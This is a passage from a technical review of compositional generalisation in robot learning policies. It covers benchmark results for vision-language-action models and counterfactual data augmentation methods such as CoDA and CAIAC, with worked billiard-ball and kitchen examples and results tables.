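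A written instruction such as "grasp the blue cup" is also a combination, of a verb, a colour and an object. In *Scale Up Strategically*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested how six large policies treat such combinations after fine-tuning on data in which two factors always occur together. In one test, the data followed the diagonal plan, with each colour occurring with only one type of object. The researchers then asked for a blue cup in a scene that contained only a blue star and a red cup. The robot could not succeed, but its choice showed whether it had learned to follow the word for the colour or the word for the object.

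They score each pair of factors as

(N₁ − N₂) / (N₁ + N₂),

where N₁ and N₂ count the trials in which the robot followed the first factor and the second. For colour against object, π0.5 scored 0.573, which means that it went by colour in about 79% of the trials in which it followed one of the two. Colour beat object type in all six policies, and size came last in five of them. The evidence that policies neglect verbs is thinner. Verbs usually lost to object types, but against colours they came out nearly even in five of the six policies. A language model judged the videos and agreed with human judges on 88.7% of a sample of 80.

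Qi and colleagues used this ranking to design a recording plan called V. It pairs one value of the neglected factor with every value of the dominant one, such as one verb with every colour, and adds two diagonals of the grid. They compared V with L and Random on a real arm, using GR00T-N1.7, a pretrained policy from NVIDIA. Each task had a four-by-four grid of instructions, and each policy had 48 trials.

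| Task and number of demonstrations | L | Random | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buns (colour and place), 100 | 22.9% | 37.5% | 54.2% |
| Buns (colour and place), 200 | 37.5% | 47.9% | 64.6% |
| Pizza (place and object), 100 | 35.4% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| Cups (verb and colour), 100 | 37.5% | 47.9% | 66.7% |

V did better with 100 demonstrations of the bun task than the other plans did with 200. The trials covered all 16 instructions, including recorded ones, so the scores do not measure performance on unseen combinations alone. L came last every time, although it had generally beaten Random in Gao and colleagues' two-factor simulations, so the best plan seems to depend on the factors and the policy. V did worse than Random for verb and size in simulation, where π0.5 reached 51% with V and 68% with Random. Qi and colleagues suggest that size is hard to learn because it depends on comparing objects,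 and that further examples of it help less reliably.

### Familiar subtasks in new tasks

The most direct recent test of unseen combinations comes from the simulated benchmark in *MESA*, by Wilcox, Chang and colleagues. They fine-tuned seven policies on 70 tasks, with 100 demonstrations each, and tested them on several sets of scenes. Every scene contained objects for more than one task, so a policy could not guess its task from the picture. The table shows the three strongest policies.

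| Test | π0 | π0-FAST | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 70 training tasks | 43.1% | 46.5% | 62.8% |
| New tasks made of trained subtasks | 27.5% | 28.9% | 46.7% |
| Tasks with object types absent from the training set | 11.6% | 8.4% | 26.4% |

All three policies succeed somewhat less often on new combinations than on the training tasks, and much less often on new objects. The comparison between new combinations and training tasks is rough, because eight of the 20 combined tasks are also longer and have an unfamiliar structure.

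A second measure, the share of completed tasks that were the right ones, helps to explain the failures. It equals S / (S + D), where S is the share of trials in which the robot does the requested task and D is the share in which it does a different task that was possible in the scene. For π0.5, the measure was 81.5% on the new combinations. S was 46.7%, so D was about 11%, and the robot completed no task in more than 40% of trials. Its main problem on these combinations was carrying out the movements. With new types of object, the measure dropped to 44.1%, so the robot did the wrong task more often than the right one.

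Another test isolates the combination of an object and a place. Three objects appeared only in one region of the table during training and only in the other at test time. On the same tasks, π0.5 fell from 73.0% to 68.6%, π0 from 64.6% to 42.2%, and GR00T-N1.6 from 46.0% to 23.2%. Moving a target is therefore not always as damaging as it was in the LIBERO tests. One difference is that only three objects were restricted, so the policies could learn from other objects how to reach the second region.

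### Generalist models that combine skills

Developers of the largest robot models now report performance on new combinations as a main result. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with about five billion parameters from the company Physical Intelligence. The model was trained on recordings from many robots, videos of people, web data and earlier models' attempts, including failed attempts. Labels on the recordings indicate speed, quality and mistakes. The model can also receive a *subgoal image*, a picture from a separate image generator that shows how the scene should look a few seconds later.

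Several of their tests require behavior that conflicts with patterns in the training data. In the training recordings, robots move food from a fridge to a microwave but never the reverse. When instructed to do the reverse, π0.7 succeeded much more often than the company's earlier models, although it needed the subgoal images to do so. This is the two-by-two problem of the earlier sections, since the instruction is for a different task from the one associated with the scene in training. In another test, π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, though all the laundry recordings in its training data came from other robots. It succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 80.6% for experienced human operators who were new to folding shirts with those arms.

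Robots still needed help with longer new tasks. In Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a robot tried to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. With only the overall instruction, it did part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person told it each step. The company then used these spoken steps to train a second model to give the instructions, and the robot could do the task without a person's help or new demonstrations of the movements. According to Ai and colleagues, success is often above 90% on tasks in the training data and between 60% and 80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot.

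Other developers make similar or broader claims. 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a robot that learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush and then did it with a banana. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) announces Dream-1, a model for robots, tasks and places it has never encountered. The models in the benchmark studies are already a generation or more behind. Docca (2026) reports in *Practice Makes Precise* that Physical Intelligence has offered newer models to outside users since October 2026 and that NVIDIA introduced GR00T 2 in November.

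### Variety, repetition and the cost of added data

Variety generally helps more than repetition. Wilcox and colleagues cite an earlier finding that generalisation follows a power law in the number of different environments, while further demonstrations in the same environment soon add very little. In simulation, Gao and colleagues found that enlarging a dataset without variation hardly improved the policy. When all five factors varied, going from 500 to 1,000 demonstrations helped significantly only under the Stair plan.

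To test the effect of variety in a very large dataset, the π0.7 team trained one version of the model without the 20% of the robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first version did substantially worse on short unseen tasks.

More varied training data does not always help, however. Wilcox and colleagues roughly doubled their training set by adding ten demonstrations of each of 736 further tasks, but kept the number of training steps the same. π0.5's score fell from 46.7% to 45.6% on new combinations of subtasks, and from 62.8% to 59.0% on the original 70 tasks. The largest gain was for π0 with objects in the unfamiliar region, from 42.2% to 54.4%. Wilcox and colleagues call the overall gains negligible and suspect that the added tasks did not vary the properties under test. The fixed number of steps may also have limited the gains, since the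 policies trained less on each original task.

Adding more demonstrations of the same tasks can also do harm. When the number of demonstrations per task rose from 10 to 100, π0.5's success rate on new combinations rose from 40.0% to 46.7%, but its success rate with new types of object fell from 32.1% to 26.4%. Wilcox and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning gradually erodes what the model learned in pretraining. Pretraining mattered more than the number of demonstrations, since π0.5 with 10 demonstrations per task outperformed π0 with 100 in every test.

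When there are few demonstrations, recording every combination can work worse than recording only some. With 100 demonstrations of the bun task, Qi and colleagues got much better results from V than from recording all 16 combinations, probably because covering all 16 left only about six demonstrations for each. Data quality also matters. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on growing shares of their laundry recordings, starting with the best 30%. Adding the poorer recordings could make the policy worse if it was trained without the labels for speed and quality, but with the labels it kept improving.

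Even data collected to address a known weakness may do little to correct it. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings with varied scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under new camera angles and from 68.7% to 77.6% under new object layouts, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% under new starting poses of the arm.

### Whether a combination is really new

Tests on real robots are slow, so most are small. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* that researchers usually run fewer than 15 trials per task. If a policy succeeds in 12 of 15 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 52% to 96%. Such a test also cannot show which combinations cause the failures.

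Liao and colleagues ran 2,331 real trials over three tasks, varying the object's position on an 11-by-11 grid, the table height and the camera. They used the results to test a procedure meant to need fewer trials. It starts with a few random configurations and fits a statistical model that predicts the policy's score everywhere on the grid, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. It then runs the trial expected to reduce the uncertainty most, and repeats the cycle. With a limit of 100 trials, this typically saved 20 to 40 trials compared with random testing. The same procedure can locate weak regions, where people can then record more demonstrations.

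Trials alone cannot show that a combination was absent from training. Someone has to search the training data, and developers do not usually release the data behind their pretrained policies, as Liao and colleagues point out. Even the developers may not know what their data contain. Physical Intelligence found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer only "after a lot of searching", along with related recordings in a public dataset. These looked quite different from the sweet potato task, so the robot did do something new, but its training had included related examples. Ai and colleagues kept the attempts from their generalisation tests out of the training data, but still consider it difficult to say definitively which tasks are "seen" or "unseen" in a dataset of that size.

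This uncertainty makes successes harder to interpret than failures. If π0.5 fails to combine two subtasks, that counts against it whether or not its pretraining included something similar, but if it succeeds, it may have either recombined familiar parts or remembered a close match. A control group can distinguish these explanations without a search of the pretraining data. Gao and colleagues' policy without variation had access to all of BridgeData V2 and solved 22 of the 90 settings, so earlier data and the unvaried demonstrations were enough for those. The best policy solved 37 more. That gain required the varied demonstrations, and the researchers knew exactly which combinations these contained.

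## Swapping independent parts between recordings

Gao and colleagues' robot handled new combinations better after people recorded varied demonstrations. With a fixed dataset, no one can vary the scene, but a program can build new combinations from the existing recordings. Pitis, Creager and Garg proposed one such method, CoDA, in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (2020). CoDA uses the fact that two billiard balls at opposite ends of a table do not affect each other for the moment, so a program can copy one ball's motion into another recording and the result will still obey the laws of physics.

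### Global and local causal graphs

A global causal graph for one time step has a node for each entity's current state, one for the action, and one for each entity's next state. An arrow runs from a current node j to a next-state node i if changing j alone can directly change i in at least one state. Any billiard ball can hit any other at some point in a game, so the global graph connects every ball to every other. It also connects a robot's two arms if they can touch, even if they rarely do.

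A *local causal model* is the same model restricted to a region L of states and actions. Each next state follows from a function

sᵢ′ = fᵢ(s, a, uᵢ),

where uᵢ is random noise. The local model keeps these functions but limits their inputs to L. An arrow from j to i remains only if L contains two points that differ in j alone and for which fᵢ gives different results. If L consists of the states in which the two arms are too far apart to touch, the arrows between them disappear and the graph splits into two separate pieces. The two arms are then *locally independent* in L.

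The region covers actions as well as states, because the robot's action can determine which objects touch. In *WhatIf* (2026), replacing a push with a grasp changes the contacts and may remove a collision, so the model builds a new graph for the new action.

Some older forms of augmentation rely on independence that always holds. A program can replace a recording's goal or recolour the table in its camera images without violating physics, because neither change affects how a kettle moves. CoDA extends this idea to independence that holds only temporarily.

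### The algorithm on three billiard balls

CoDA works on two recorded transitions at a time:

1. It computes a *mask* for each transition, which is a table of zeros and ones that lists the arrows in the local graph.
2. It uses the masks to divide the entities of each transition into groups that do not affect one another.
3. It picks a group, or several groups together, that is independent of the rest in both transitions. It copies the current and next states of that group from one transition into the other, along with any action that belongs to it.
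4. It computes the mask of the new transition, keeps the transition if the copied group is still independent of the rest, and otherwise discards it.

Suppose billiard balls are 5.7 cm wide and roll at most 3 cm per step. Two balls whose centres start at least 12 cm apart cannot touch during the step, so the mask can mark them as independent. The table shows three invented recordings of one step, with each ball's position before and after in centimetres. It omits velocity, which is also part of a ball's state.

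| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording 1 | (20, 20) → (22, 20) | (60, 40) → (60, 43) | (100, 20) → (98, 20) |
| Recording 2 | (40, 60) → (40, 58) | (90, 60) → (93, 60) | (26, 24) → (26, 21) |
| Recording 3 | (30, 70) → (33, 70) | (70, 30) → (67.3, 30) | (76, 30) → (75.7, 30) |

In recording 3, the blue ball rolls into the green one, which was at rest. Here are four attempts to change recording 1:

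| Copied into recording 1 | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Green from recording 2 | kept | all the balls are at least 41 cm apart |
| Green from recording 3 | rejected before copying | blue is hitting green |
| Green and blue from recording 3 | kept | red is 51 cm from the collision |
| Blue from recording 2 | rejected after copying | blue is now 7 cm from red |

If the program copied the green ball from recording 3 alone, the ball would start rolling with nothing touching it. Copying the green and blue balls together keeps the cause of the motion. The blue ball from recording 2 was far from everything in its own recording, but if copied into recording 1, it would end the step with its centre 4 cm from the centre of the red ball, so the two solid balls would overlap.

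### What swapping adds

Suppose there are n recorded transitions in a region where the graph has m independent groups. A new transition can take each group from any of the n recordings, so there are

n × n × … × n = nᵐ

combinations. Recordings 1 and 2 give 2³ = 8. Two of these are the originals, and two put the blue ball too close to the red one, which leaves four new transitions. Pitis and colleagues give a larger example with 2,000 transitions of four moving shapes. If 80% of the transitions contain no collision, there are 1,600⁴ combinations, or about 6.5 trillion.

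Swapping creates new combinations only from states that each entity already had in some recording. If the red ball never rolled along the far cushion in any recording, no swap will put it there. Swapping expands the joint support without changing the marginal supports, so it can help with unseen combinations but not with unseen parts.

Swapping may not even reach every unseen combination. In the earlier grid for the microwave and the sliding cabinet, it could fill three of the four empty cells. A program can copy an open cabinet into a moment when the microwave is closed or the arm is opening it, and a closed microwave into a moment when the arm is sliding the cabinet. But if each door is half open only while the arm is moving it, the dataset has no half-open door that is independent of the arm, so the cell with both doors half open stays empty.

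NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2020 and published four reviews with it. One reviewer objected that the new samples contain no new information. Every swapped transition does follow from the recordings and the mask, but an ordinary network is not given information about which objects are independent, and swapping supplies it as examples. The meta-reviewer asked why the learning algorithm should not use the independence directly. One advantage of changing only the data is that it works with any kind of policy network.

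### When a swapped transition is feasible

A swapped transition is feasible if the real environment would produce its next state from its current state and action. For CoDA, this depends on four conditions:

- The copied group is independent of the rest in both source transitions.
- It is still independent of the rest in the new transition.
- Each group follows the same law of motion in all three transitions.
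- No hidden factor affects several groups at once.

Pitis and colleagues use an example of two rooms, one of them icy, to explain the need for a shared law of motion. Suppose a command moves a robot 10 cm on a dry floor and 3 cm on ice. The floor never changes within a room, so it makes no difference to how the robot moves there. A program that considers each room separately would therefore treat the floor and the robot as independent. It could copy the icy floor into a recording from the dry room, creating a false recording of a robot moving 10 cm on ice. Checking the new transition would not catch the error if the program again considered only the icy room.

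They prove that two groups are independent in the union of two regions if and only if they are independent in each region and follow the same functions in both. These conditions are enough because they ensure that the robot moves the same way in any two states that differ only in the floor. If both states are in the same region, the floor makes no difference there. If they are in different regions, the robot's own inputs and the function are still the same, so its movements are too. The proof does not apply to the icy example, because the functions differ between the regions.

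The algorithm tests for independence but not for a shared law of motion. In their appendix, Pitis and colleagues assume that the mask is sufficient and leave a proper test to future work. The algorithm also does not check for hidden factors. If the billiard table were tilted in one recording and the recorded state omitted the tilt, a swap could produce two balls that roll as if on different slopes.

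Checking the new transition is also least reliable for unrecorded combinations, where the check matters most, because the mask is learned from recorded ones. Armengol Urpí and colleagues leave this check out of their own swapping method for that reason, and accept a small share of infeasible transitions.

### When the recorded action is still right

A feasible transition can still show a bad action. Suppose a robot's hand moves 4 cm per step straight towards a microwave, while a pot stands at the far end of the counter. A swap puts the pot 30 cm ahead of the hand. If the mask treats the two as independent whenever they are more than 10 cm apart, it accepts the steps that start 30, 26, 22, 18 and 14 cm from the pot. Each step is physically correct, because the hand moves 4 cm and the pot stays still, but a person would have steered around the pot. The dataset gains five examples of the hand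 moving towards the pot and none of the collision, because the mask rejects the next step.

*Understanding when Dynamics-Invariant Data Augmentations Benefit Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Updates* (Corrado and Hanna, 2023) uses the usual definition, under which a transition is valid if P(s′ | s, a) > 0 and the reward equals r(s, a). A transition can meet both requirements even if its action is a poor choice.

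Behaviour cloning treats every action in the dataset as the right one. If the data for a blocked path contain one recorded detour and three steps straight ahead created by swapping, the policy that fits them best goes straight ahead 75% of the time.

Offline reinforcement learning values an action by the rewards it leads to. Suppose opening the microwave earns a reward of 1, a detour takes 20 steps, and the discount factor is 0.98. The detour is then worth 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67. If hitting the pot ends the attempt with no reward, going straight ahead is worth 0, however often it appears in the data. A swapped step towards the pot is useful evidence here because it correctly shows where the action leads.

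This only works if the program recalculates the reward for the new configuration, since the recorded reward belongs to the old one. The mask has rejected the swapped examples of hitting the pot, so to learn that collisions are bad, the learner also needs real recordings of similar collisions or a network that extrapolates correctly.

For behaviour cloning, the swap must leave the demonstrator's choice of action unchanged. Ameperosa, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *RoCoDA*, divide the state into a part s_C that is relevant to the action and a part s_I that is not, and write the condition as

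π(s_C, s_I) = π(s_C).

A program may then replace s_I and keep the action. This requirement differs from local independence, which concerns only the next step. A good action can depend on objects that will matter much later, as in the earlier pool example. Pitis and colleagues note in *MoCoDA* that brief, separate interactions can soon link all the objects in a scene, although some scenes have objects that never interact. The kitchen is more like those scenes, so swapping an open cabinet is usually safer than swapping a pot on the counter.

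Moving objects make the condition harder to meet. *Static In, Dynamic Out* (2026) points out that a policy that commits to several actions at once has to aim for where an object will be when those actions end. If a swap replaces a stationary cup with a moving one, the recorded grasp may miss it.

If a policy's goal is a later state of the same recording, the program has to change the cabinet in the goal as well as in the current state. Suppose the cabinet is closed in both states and the program opens it only in the current one. The goal then includes closing the cabinet, and reaching for the microwave may no longer be the right action.

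Corrado, Qu and colleagues (2023) tested augmented data that are feasible but show poor actions in *Guided Data Augmentation for Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. They moved and rotated recordings at random instead of swapping objects, so an altered recording might show a robot in a maze walking away from its goal. In the smallest maze for a simulated four-legged robot, random augmentation made behaviour cloning and two offline reinforcement learning methods perform worse than no augmentation. In the medium maze and a parking task, it harmed behaviour cloning and one of the other two methods. It often helped in simpler mazes and in simulated football.

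They also tried a guided version, in which hand-written rules allowed only changes that brought the robot closer to completing the task. It almost always did better. A real football robot with a single recording to learn from scored in 7 of 10 attempts from a difficult starting position with guided augmentation, and in none with random augmentation or no augmentation. Poor actions can therefore harm reinforcement learning too. In the simulated tests, this is likely because both reinforcement learning methods keep the policy close to the actions in the data, and so partly imitate them.

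Another safeguard is to run the new demonstrations. *DREAM* (2026) keeps a generated demonstration only if the task succeeds and the robot does not disturb any static objects. Running them requires a simulator or a real robot, whereas CoDA requires only the recordings and a mask.

### Results in Pong

Pitis and colleagues tested CoDA with offline reinforcement learning on a version of the video game Pong. The game has three entities, two paddles and a ball, and four numbers describe the position and velocity of each. The reward is 1 when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle and −1 when it gets past the player's own. The recordings came from a trained policy with added noise, and networks learned both the mask and the reward from them. The comparison method, a model-based one called MBPO, generated artificial transitions using seven networks trained to predict the next state. The table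 gives success rates in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

| Recorded transitions | Recordings only | With MBPO, 1 per real one | With CoDA, 1 per real one | With CoDA, 3 per real one | With CoDA, 5 per real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2 | 18.5 | 43.8 | 40.9 | 38.4 |
| 50,000 | 22.8 | 36.6 | 66.6 | 64.4 | 62.5 |
| 100,000 | 63.0 | 66.4 | 77.8 | 82.7 | 76.6 |
| 250,000 | 78.2 | 77.9 | 85.0 | 87.8 | 87.0 |

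Swapping helped at every dataset size, and it helped small datasets most. A policy trained on 50,000 recorded transitions, plus one swapped transition for each, did about as well as one trained on 100,000 recorded transitions. Using five swapped transitions per recorded transition worked slightly worse than using three, which Pitis and colleagues attribute to the shift in the data distribution. The benefit therefore levels off long before the program has used all nᵐ combinations.

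Finding independent groups also proved easier than predicting next states. With 250,000 transitions, the success rate fell from 78.2% to 44.2% when Pitis and colleagues used the mask network to generate next states, but rose when they used the same network only to decide what to swap.

These gains would probably not carry over to behaviour cloning. A swap can move the ball to the other side of the screen without changing the paddle's action, so a policy that imitated the swapped data would learn to ignore the ball when moving the paddle. The experiment shows that swapping improves learning from a small dataset, but it does not directly test unseen combinations because it did not withhold particular combinations from training.

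### True and learned masks

The masks in Pong came from a transformer, a type of network that assigns a weight to each input when it computes an output. Pitis and colleagues trained it to predict the next state, multiplied the weights from its layers together, and counted an influence wherever the product exceeded a threshold.

They compared learned masks with the simulator's true masks in a simulation of four shapes that move around a box and collide. The policy could practise in this environment and had to bring between one and four shapes to target positions. Swapping with the true masks always worked best. Swapping with learned masks did better than no swapping, but left what they call a "sizable gap" to the true masks. The results come from only three runs per task.

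The NeurIPS reviewers question the learned masks in particular. One asks whether a wrong mask could make performance worse. Another points out that the method is not guaranteed to find true causes, since a third object can make two others move together. A network trained to predict may then use one object's movement to predict the other's.

The evidence on wrong masks is mixed. Pitis and colleagues trained a network to predict the four shapes' movements from 2,000 transitions. Adding 35,000 swapped transitions with true masks stopped it from overfitting, and even swaps that ignored all collisions helped slightly. But in the kitchen, CoDA's learned masks did not capture the right structure.

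If a mask omits a real influence, the program may create impossible transitions, but including an influence that does not exist only rules out some possible swaps. A cautious rule can therefore work well without being accurate. In two simulated tasks, in which a robot pushes a block or slides two pucks, Pitis and colleagues treated the gripper and the objects as independent when they were more than 10 cm apart, which roughly halved the practice the robot needed. *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses a learned model to estimate whether an object would have moved differently if another object had not been there.

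### Missing interactions and unreachable scenes

Swaps mostly use moments when objects do not affect one another, so they make interactions rarer in the training data. If 20% of the recorded transitions contain a collision and the program adds three collision-free transitions for each recorded one, the share falls to 5%. The NeurIPS meta-review warns that this may harm the policy when objects interact, and criticises the lack of experiments on it. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge the bias but found their policies reasonably robust to large proportions of swapped data. Their Pong results support this for a game where paddle and ball often touch, but not for tasks where a rare collision has serious consequences.

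The meta-review also objects that some swapped scenes could never arise. For example, two balls may each follow a possible path even though no single opening shot could produce both. The next state in such a transition can still be correct, because it depends only on the current state and action, not on how the scene came about. Training on scenes that never occur may waste some of the network's capacity. But a scene missing from the recordings may still be possible. No kitchen recording shows the cabinet open and everything else untouched, yet a person can create that scene by leaving the cabinet open.

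## Measuring which objects the agent affects

Before a program can copy an open cabinet into another recording, it has to establish that the robot is not affecting the cabinet at that moment. CoDA does this by learning the whole local graph. For the eleven kitchen entities, the graph has 132 possible arrows, 121 between entities and 11 from the action. Armengol Urpí and colleagues' method, CAIAC (Causal Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation), considers only the 11 arrows from the action.

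CAIAC fills in the other 121 arrows by assuming that every entity affects its own next state and no entity affects another. This is nearly true in the kitchen, where items move mainly because the robot moves them, but clearly false for billiard balls. CAIAC can still handle some contact between objects. If the robot pushes one cube into another within a single time step, its action changes the next state of both, so CAIAC treats both as affected and keeps them together. But if a cube slides free and hits another one later, the robot's action at that moment affects neither, and CAIAC may separate them.

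### Causal action influence

*Causal action influence* is a measure that Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius proposed in 2021. For entity j in state s, it is the mutual information between the robot's action and the entity's next state:

Cⱼ(s) = I(Sⱼ′; A | S = s) = E[KL(P(sⱼ′ | s, a) ‖ P(sⱼ′ | s))].

Here P(sⱼ′ | s, a) is the distribution of the entity's next state if the robot takes action a, and P(sⱼ′ | s) is the average of these distributions over all actions. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only if they are the same. The influence is therefore zero exactly when the action does not affect the entity's next state.

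To estimate the agent's influence on each entity, Armengol Urpí and colleagues train a network that predicts a mean and a variance for the entity's next state. For each recorded state, the program draws 64 actions at random from the full range of commands and makes a prediction for each. It then averages the divergence of each prediction from the mixture of all 64. The network predicts only one step ahead, so its errors do not build up over time.

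Suppose that a kettle stays in place under most of the 64 actions, while the rest knock it to one clearly different position. With natural logarithms, its influence is:

| Actions that move the kettle | Influence |
|---|---|
| 0 of 64 | 0 |
| 1 of 64 | 0.08 |
| 4 of 64 | 0.23 |
| 32 of 64 | 0.69 |

The program treats an entity as unaffected if its influence is at or below a threshold θ. In the kitchen, θ is 0.2, so the kettle counts as unaffected if only one of the 64 actions would move it and as affected if four would.

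The measure depends on what the robot could have done in that state, rather than on what it did. A kettle within reach therefore counts as affected even if the recorded movement left it alone. This error only rules out some possible swaps. Missing an object that the robot did affect is more harmful. If only one action in 64 flips a light switch and the person chose that action, the switch counts as unaffected, and the program may then replace the moving switch with one that stays still.

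The estimate also depends on how much uncertainty the network predicts. If two equally likely actions put a cube in places 1 cm apart, the influence is 0.69 when the predicted standard deviation is 1 mm, but only about 0.001 when it is 10 cm. A threshold that works for one network and task may therefore fail for another. Armengol Urpí and colleagues used a threshold of 0.05 for a simulated robot pushing two cubes and 2.0 for the same type of robot lifting one of four cubes.

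The choice of actions to sample also matters. *CAIMAN* (Yuan, Cheng et al., 2025) uses the same measure, again with 64 samples, to reward a four-legged robot for finding ways to push a box. It samples only velocities close to the current one, because the robot cannot carry out every command in every state. After training in simulation, the policy also worked on a real robot. But the robot learned by practising, so the result does not show that a fixed dataset is enough to estimate influence.

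### How CAIAC swaps objects

With the influences computed, the program makes new examples as follows:

1. It takes a recorded transition and lists the entities that the robot is not affecting.
2. For each of them, it draws another transition at random from the dataset.
3. If the same entity is unaffected there too, it copies that entity's current and next states into the first transition.
4. It keeps the recorded action and adds the result to the training data.

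A new example can therefore combine objects from several recordings. When the learner trains on short sequences instead of single steps, an object must be unaffected throughout the sequence to be swapped. In the kitchen, the program swaps objects before it chooses a later state as the goal, so the goal also includes the swapped objects.

CAIAC omits CoDA's final check that the copied entities are still independent in their new surroundings. This matters little for kitchen items that each have their own place, but loose objects can end up overlapping. If the centres of two 5 cm cubes were placed uniformly and independently at random in a 50 cm square, with the cubes' sides parallel to its edges, the cubes would overlap about 3.6% of the time. A swapped cube could also end up where the gripper is.

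### The microwave and the kettle

The first experiment recreates the earlier example of a robot with two jobs. Armengol Urpí and colleagues took about 50 short demonstrations of each job from the kitchen data. The cabinet was always open in the microwave demonstrations and always closed in the kettle demonstrations. They then tested both jobs with the cabinet closed, so the robot faced a familiar combination in the kettle job and an unseen one in the microwave job.

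The experiments compared CAIAC with no augmentation, CoDA with a learned mask, and a restricted version of CoDA called CoDA-action. Like CAIAC, CoDA-action estimates only the action's influence, but it does so from a transformer's attention weights. Comparing the two shows how much CAIAC's influence measure contributes.

All four policies could move the kettle. With CAIAC, the robot opened the microwave as reliably as it moved the kettle. CoDA succeeded at the microwave in about 20% of trials, and the policy without augmentation failed. CoDA-action also did very badly, because the attention weights indicated that the action had little influence on anything, including the robot's own arm. A program that relies on such weights can combine an arm movement from one recording with an action from another.

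This is strong evidence that CAIAC can remove a specific spurious correlation. The robot never controlled the cabinet in these demonstrations, and both cabinet states appeared in the data, so CAIAC had the data it needed to create the missing combination.

The researchers also varied the share of artificial examples in each training batch. Success with the microwave improved as this share rose to 90%, while success with the kettle hardly changed. When all the examples were artificial, success with the microwave fell and varied widely between training runs. The researchers attribute this to a bias in which situations the artificial examples represent, and conclude that training still needs some real data.

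### The kitchen with random starting states

A second experiment used the three merged kitchen datasets and tested six tasks, one at a time. Before each trial, the researchers put each object not involved in the task into a random state with probability 0.5 and otherwise left it in its usual state. The robot's goal included leaving these objects as they were. If all nine other objects were randomized this way, only one trial in 512 would start with all of them as in the recordings.

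The table shows success rates over ten training runs, with 20 trials per job, and the share of recordings that begin with each job.

| Job | Recordings that begin with it | CAIAC | CoDA | CoDA-action | No augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 30% | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Microwave | 60% | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Bottom burner | 10% | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Sliding cabinet | 0% | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
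| Light switch | 0% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hinged cabinet | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

CAIAC's improvement is very large on the kettle and microwave tasks. Armengol Urpí and colleagues describe CAIAC as significantly better on six of seven tasks, but they list only six tasks, and their evidence is weaker than the claim suggests. The confidence intervals of CAIAC and CoDA overlap on the sliding cabinet task, and no method solved the last two tasks to any useful degree.

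They attribute the low scores to a gap in the recordings. Each trial starts with the arm in its usual starting pose, but in the recordings people always reached the sliding cabinet, the light switch and the hinged cabinet from a different pose, after another task. This pairing of arm pose and goal is also an unseen combination, but CAIAC cannot create it. The action always affects the arm, so a correct program never swaps the arm, and every artificial example keeps the arm's recorded path.

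Missing demonstrations probably do not explain all of the failures with the burner. The merged data contain about 1,200 recordings, so about 120 begin with the bottom burner, although the three datasets share some recordings. In the first experiment, about 50 demonstrations were enough for the microwave. The policies may fail on the burner because most recordings start with a different movement, or because a small knob requires more precision. Testing the same policies from the usual starting scene would show how many of the failures are unrelated to unfamiliar objects.

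### Cubes on a table

The next experiment used the four aligned cubes described earlier. Only five of the 625 test layouts appear in the training data. Half of the training episodes came from a policy that succeeded about 95% of the time, and half from random actions. The robot used offline reinforcement learning combined with behaviour cloning to learn to lift a chosen cube. Artificial data made up 90% of each training batch.

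CAIAC reached a high success rate, while the other methods, including CoDA and RSC, did much worse. RSC changes an object's state by a simple rule and predicts the outcome with a learned model. CAIAC's success fits the structure of the data, because the robot usually handles one cube at a time and the program can therefore take the other three from different recordings and break the alignment.

The last experiment had no such bias. A simulated robot had to push two cubes to target positions, and the cubes started in random places in both training and testing. With all 20,000 episodes, CAIAC did about as well as no augmentation. With a fifth of the episodes, it did significantly better, although a model that generated whole transitions did better still. Swapping therefore helped only when the recordings left gaps in the combinations, as one would expect if it helps by filling them. CoDA, CoDA-action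 and RSC all did worse than no augmentation with either amount of data.

CoDA had succeeded in a similar pushing task, but there Pitis and colleagues used a hand-written distance rule instead of a learned mask. Armengol Urpí and colleagues used such a rule to test the influence estimates, assuming that the robot cannot affect a cube more than 7 cm away. They scored how well each method separated the moments within this distance from the rest, with 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Causal action influence scored about 0.9, with similar results across ten trained networks.

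The attention weights were inaccurate and varied so much between networks that no single threshold worked for every network. In one episode, the weights did not even show that a cube's current position affects its next one.

### Feasibility and coverage

The researchers replayed the artificial kitchen sequences to check whether they were physically possible. They set the simulator to the first state of an artificial sequence, carried out the recorded actions, and compared the final state with the one the swap had produced. They did this 50 times per sequence to allow for randomness in the simulator, fitted a Gaussian distribution to the 50 outcomes, and computed how likely the artificial final state was under it.

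Most of CAIAC's sequences were likely outcomes, so the missing check did little harm in the kitchen. Some sequences from CoDA and CoDA-action were also possible, but most had a very low likelihood. The test covers only the physics, so it doesn't show whether the recorded action is still a good one.

A second check measured how many configurations the data covered. The researchers divided each object's states into two groups, which gives 2ᴺ coarse configurations for N objects, and counted the share that appeared in 1,000 samples:

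| Data | Share of coarse configurations covered | Replay in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 0.30 | real by definition |
| CoDA-action | 0.42 | mostly infeasible |
| CoDA | 0.48 | mostly infeasible |
| CAIAC | 0.52 | mostly feasible |

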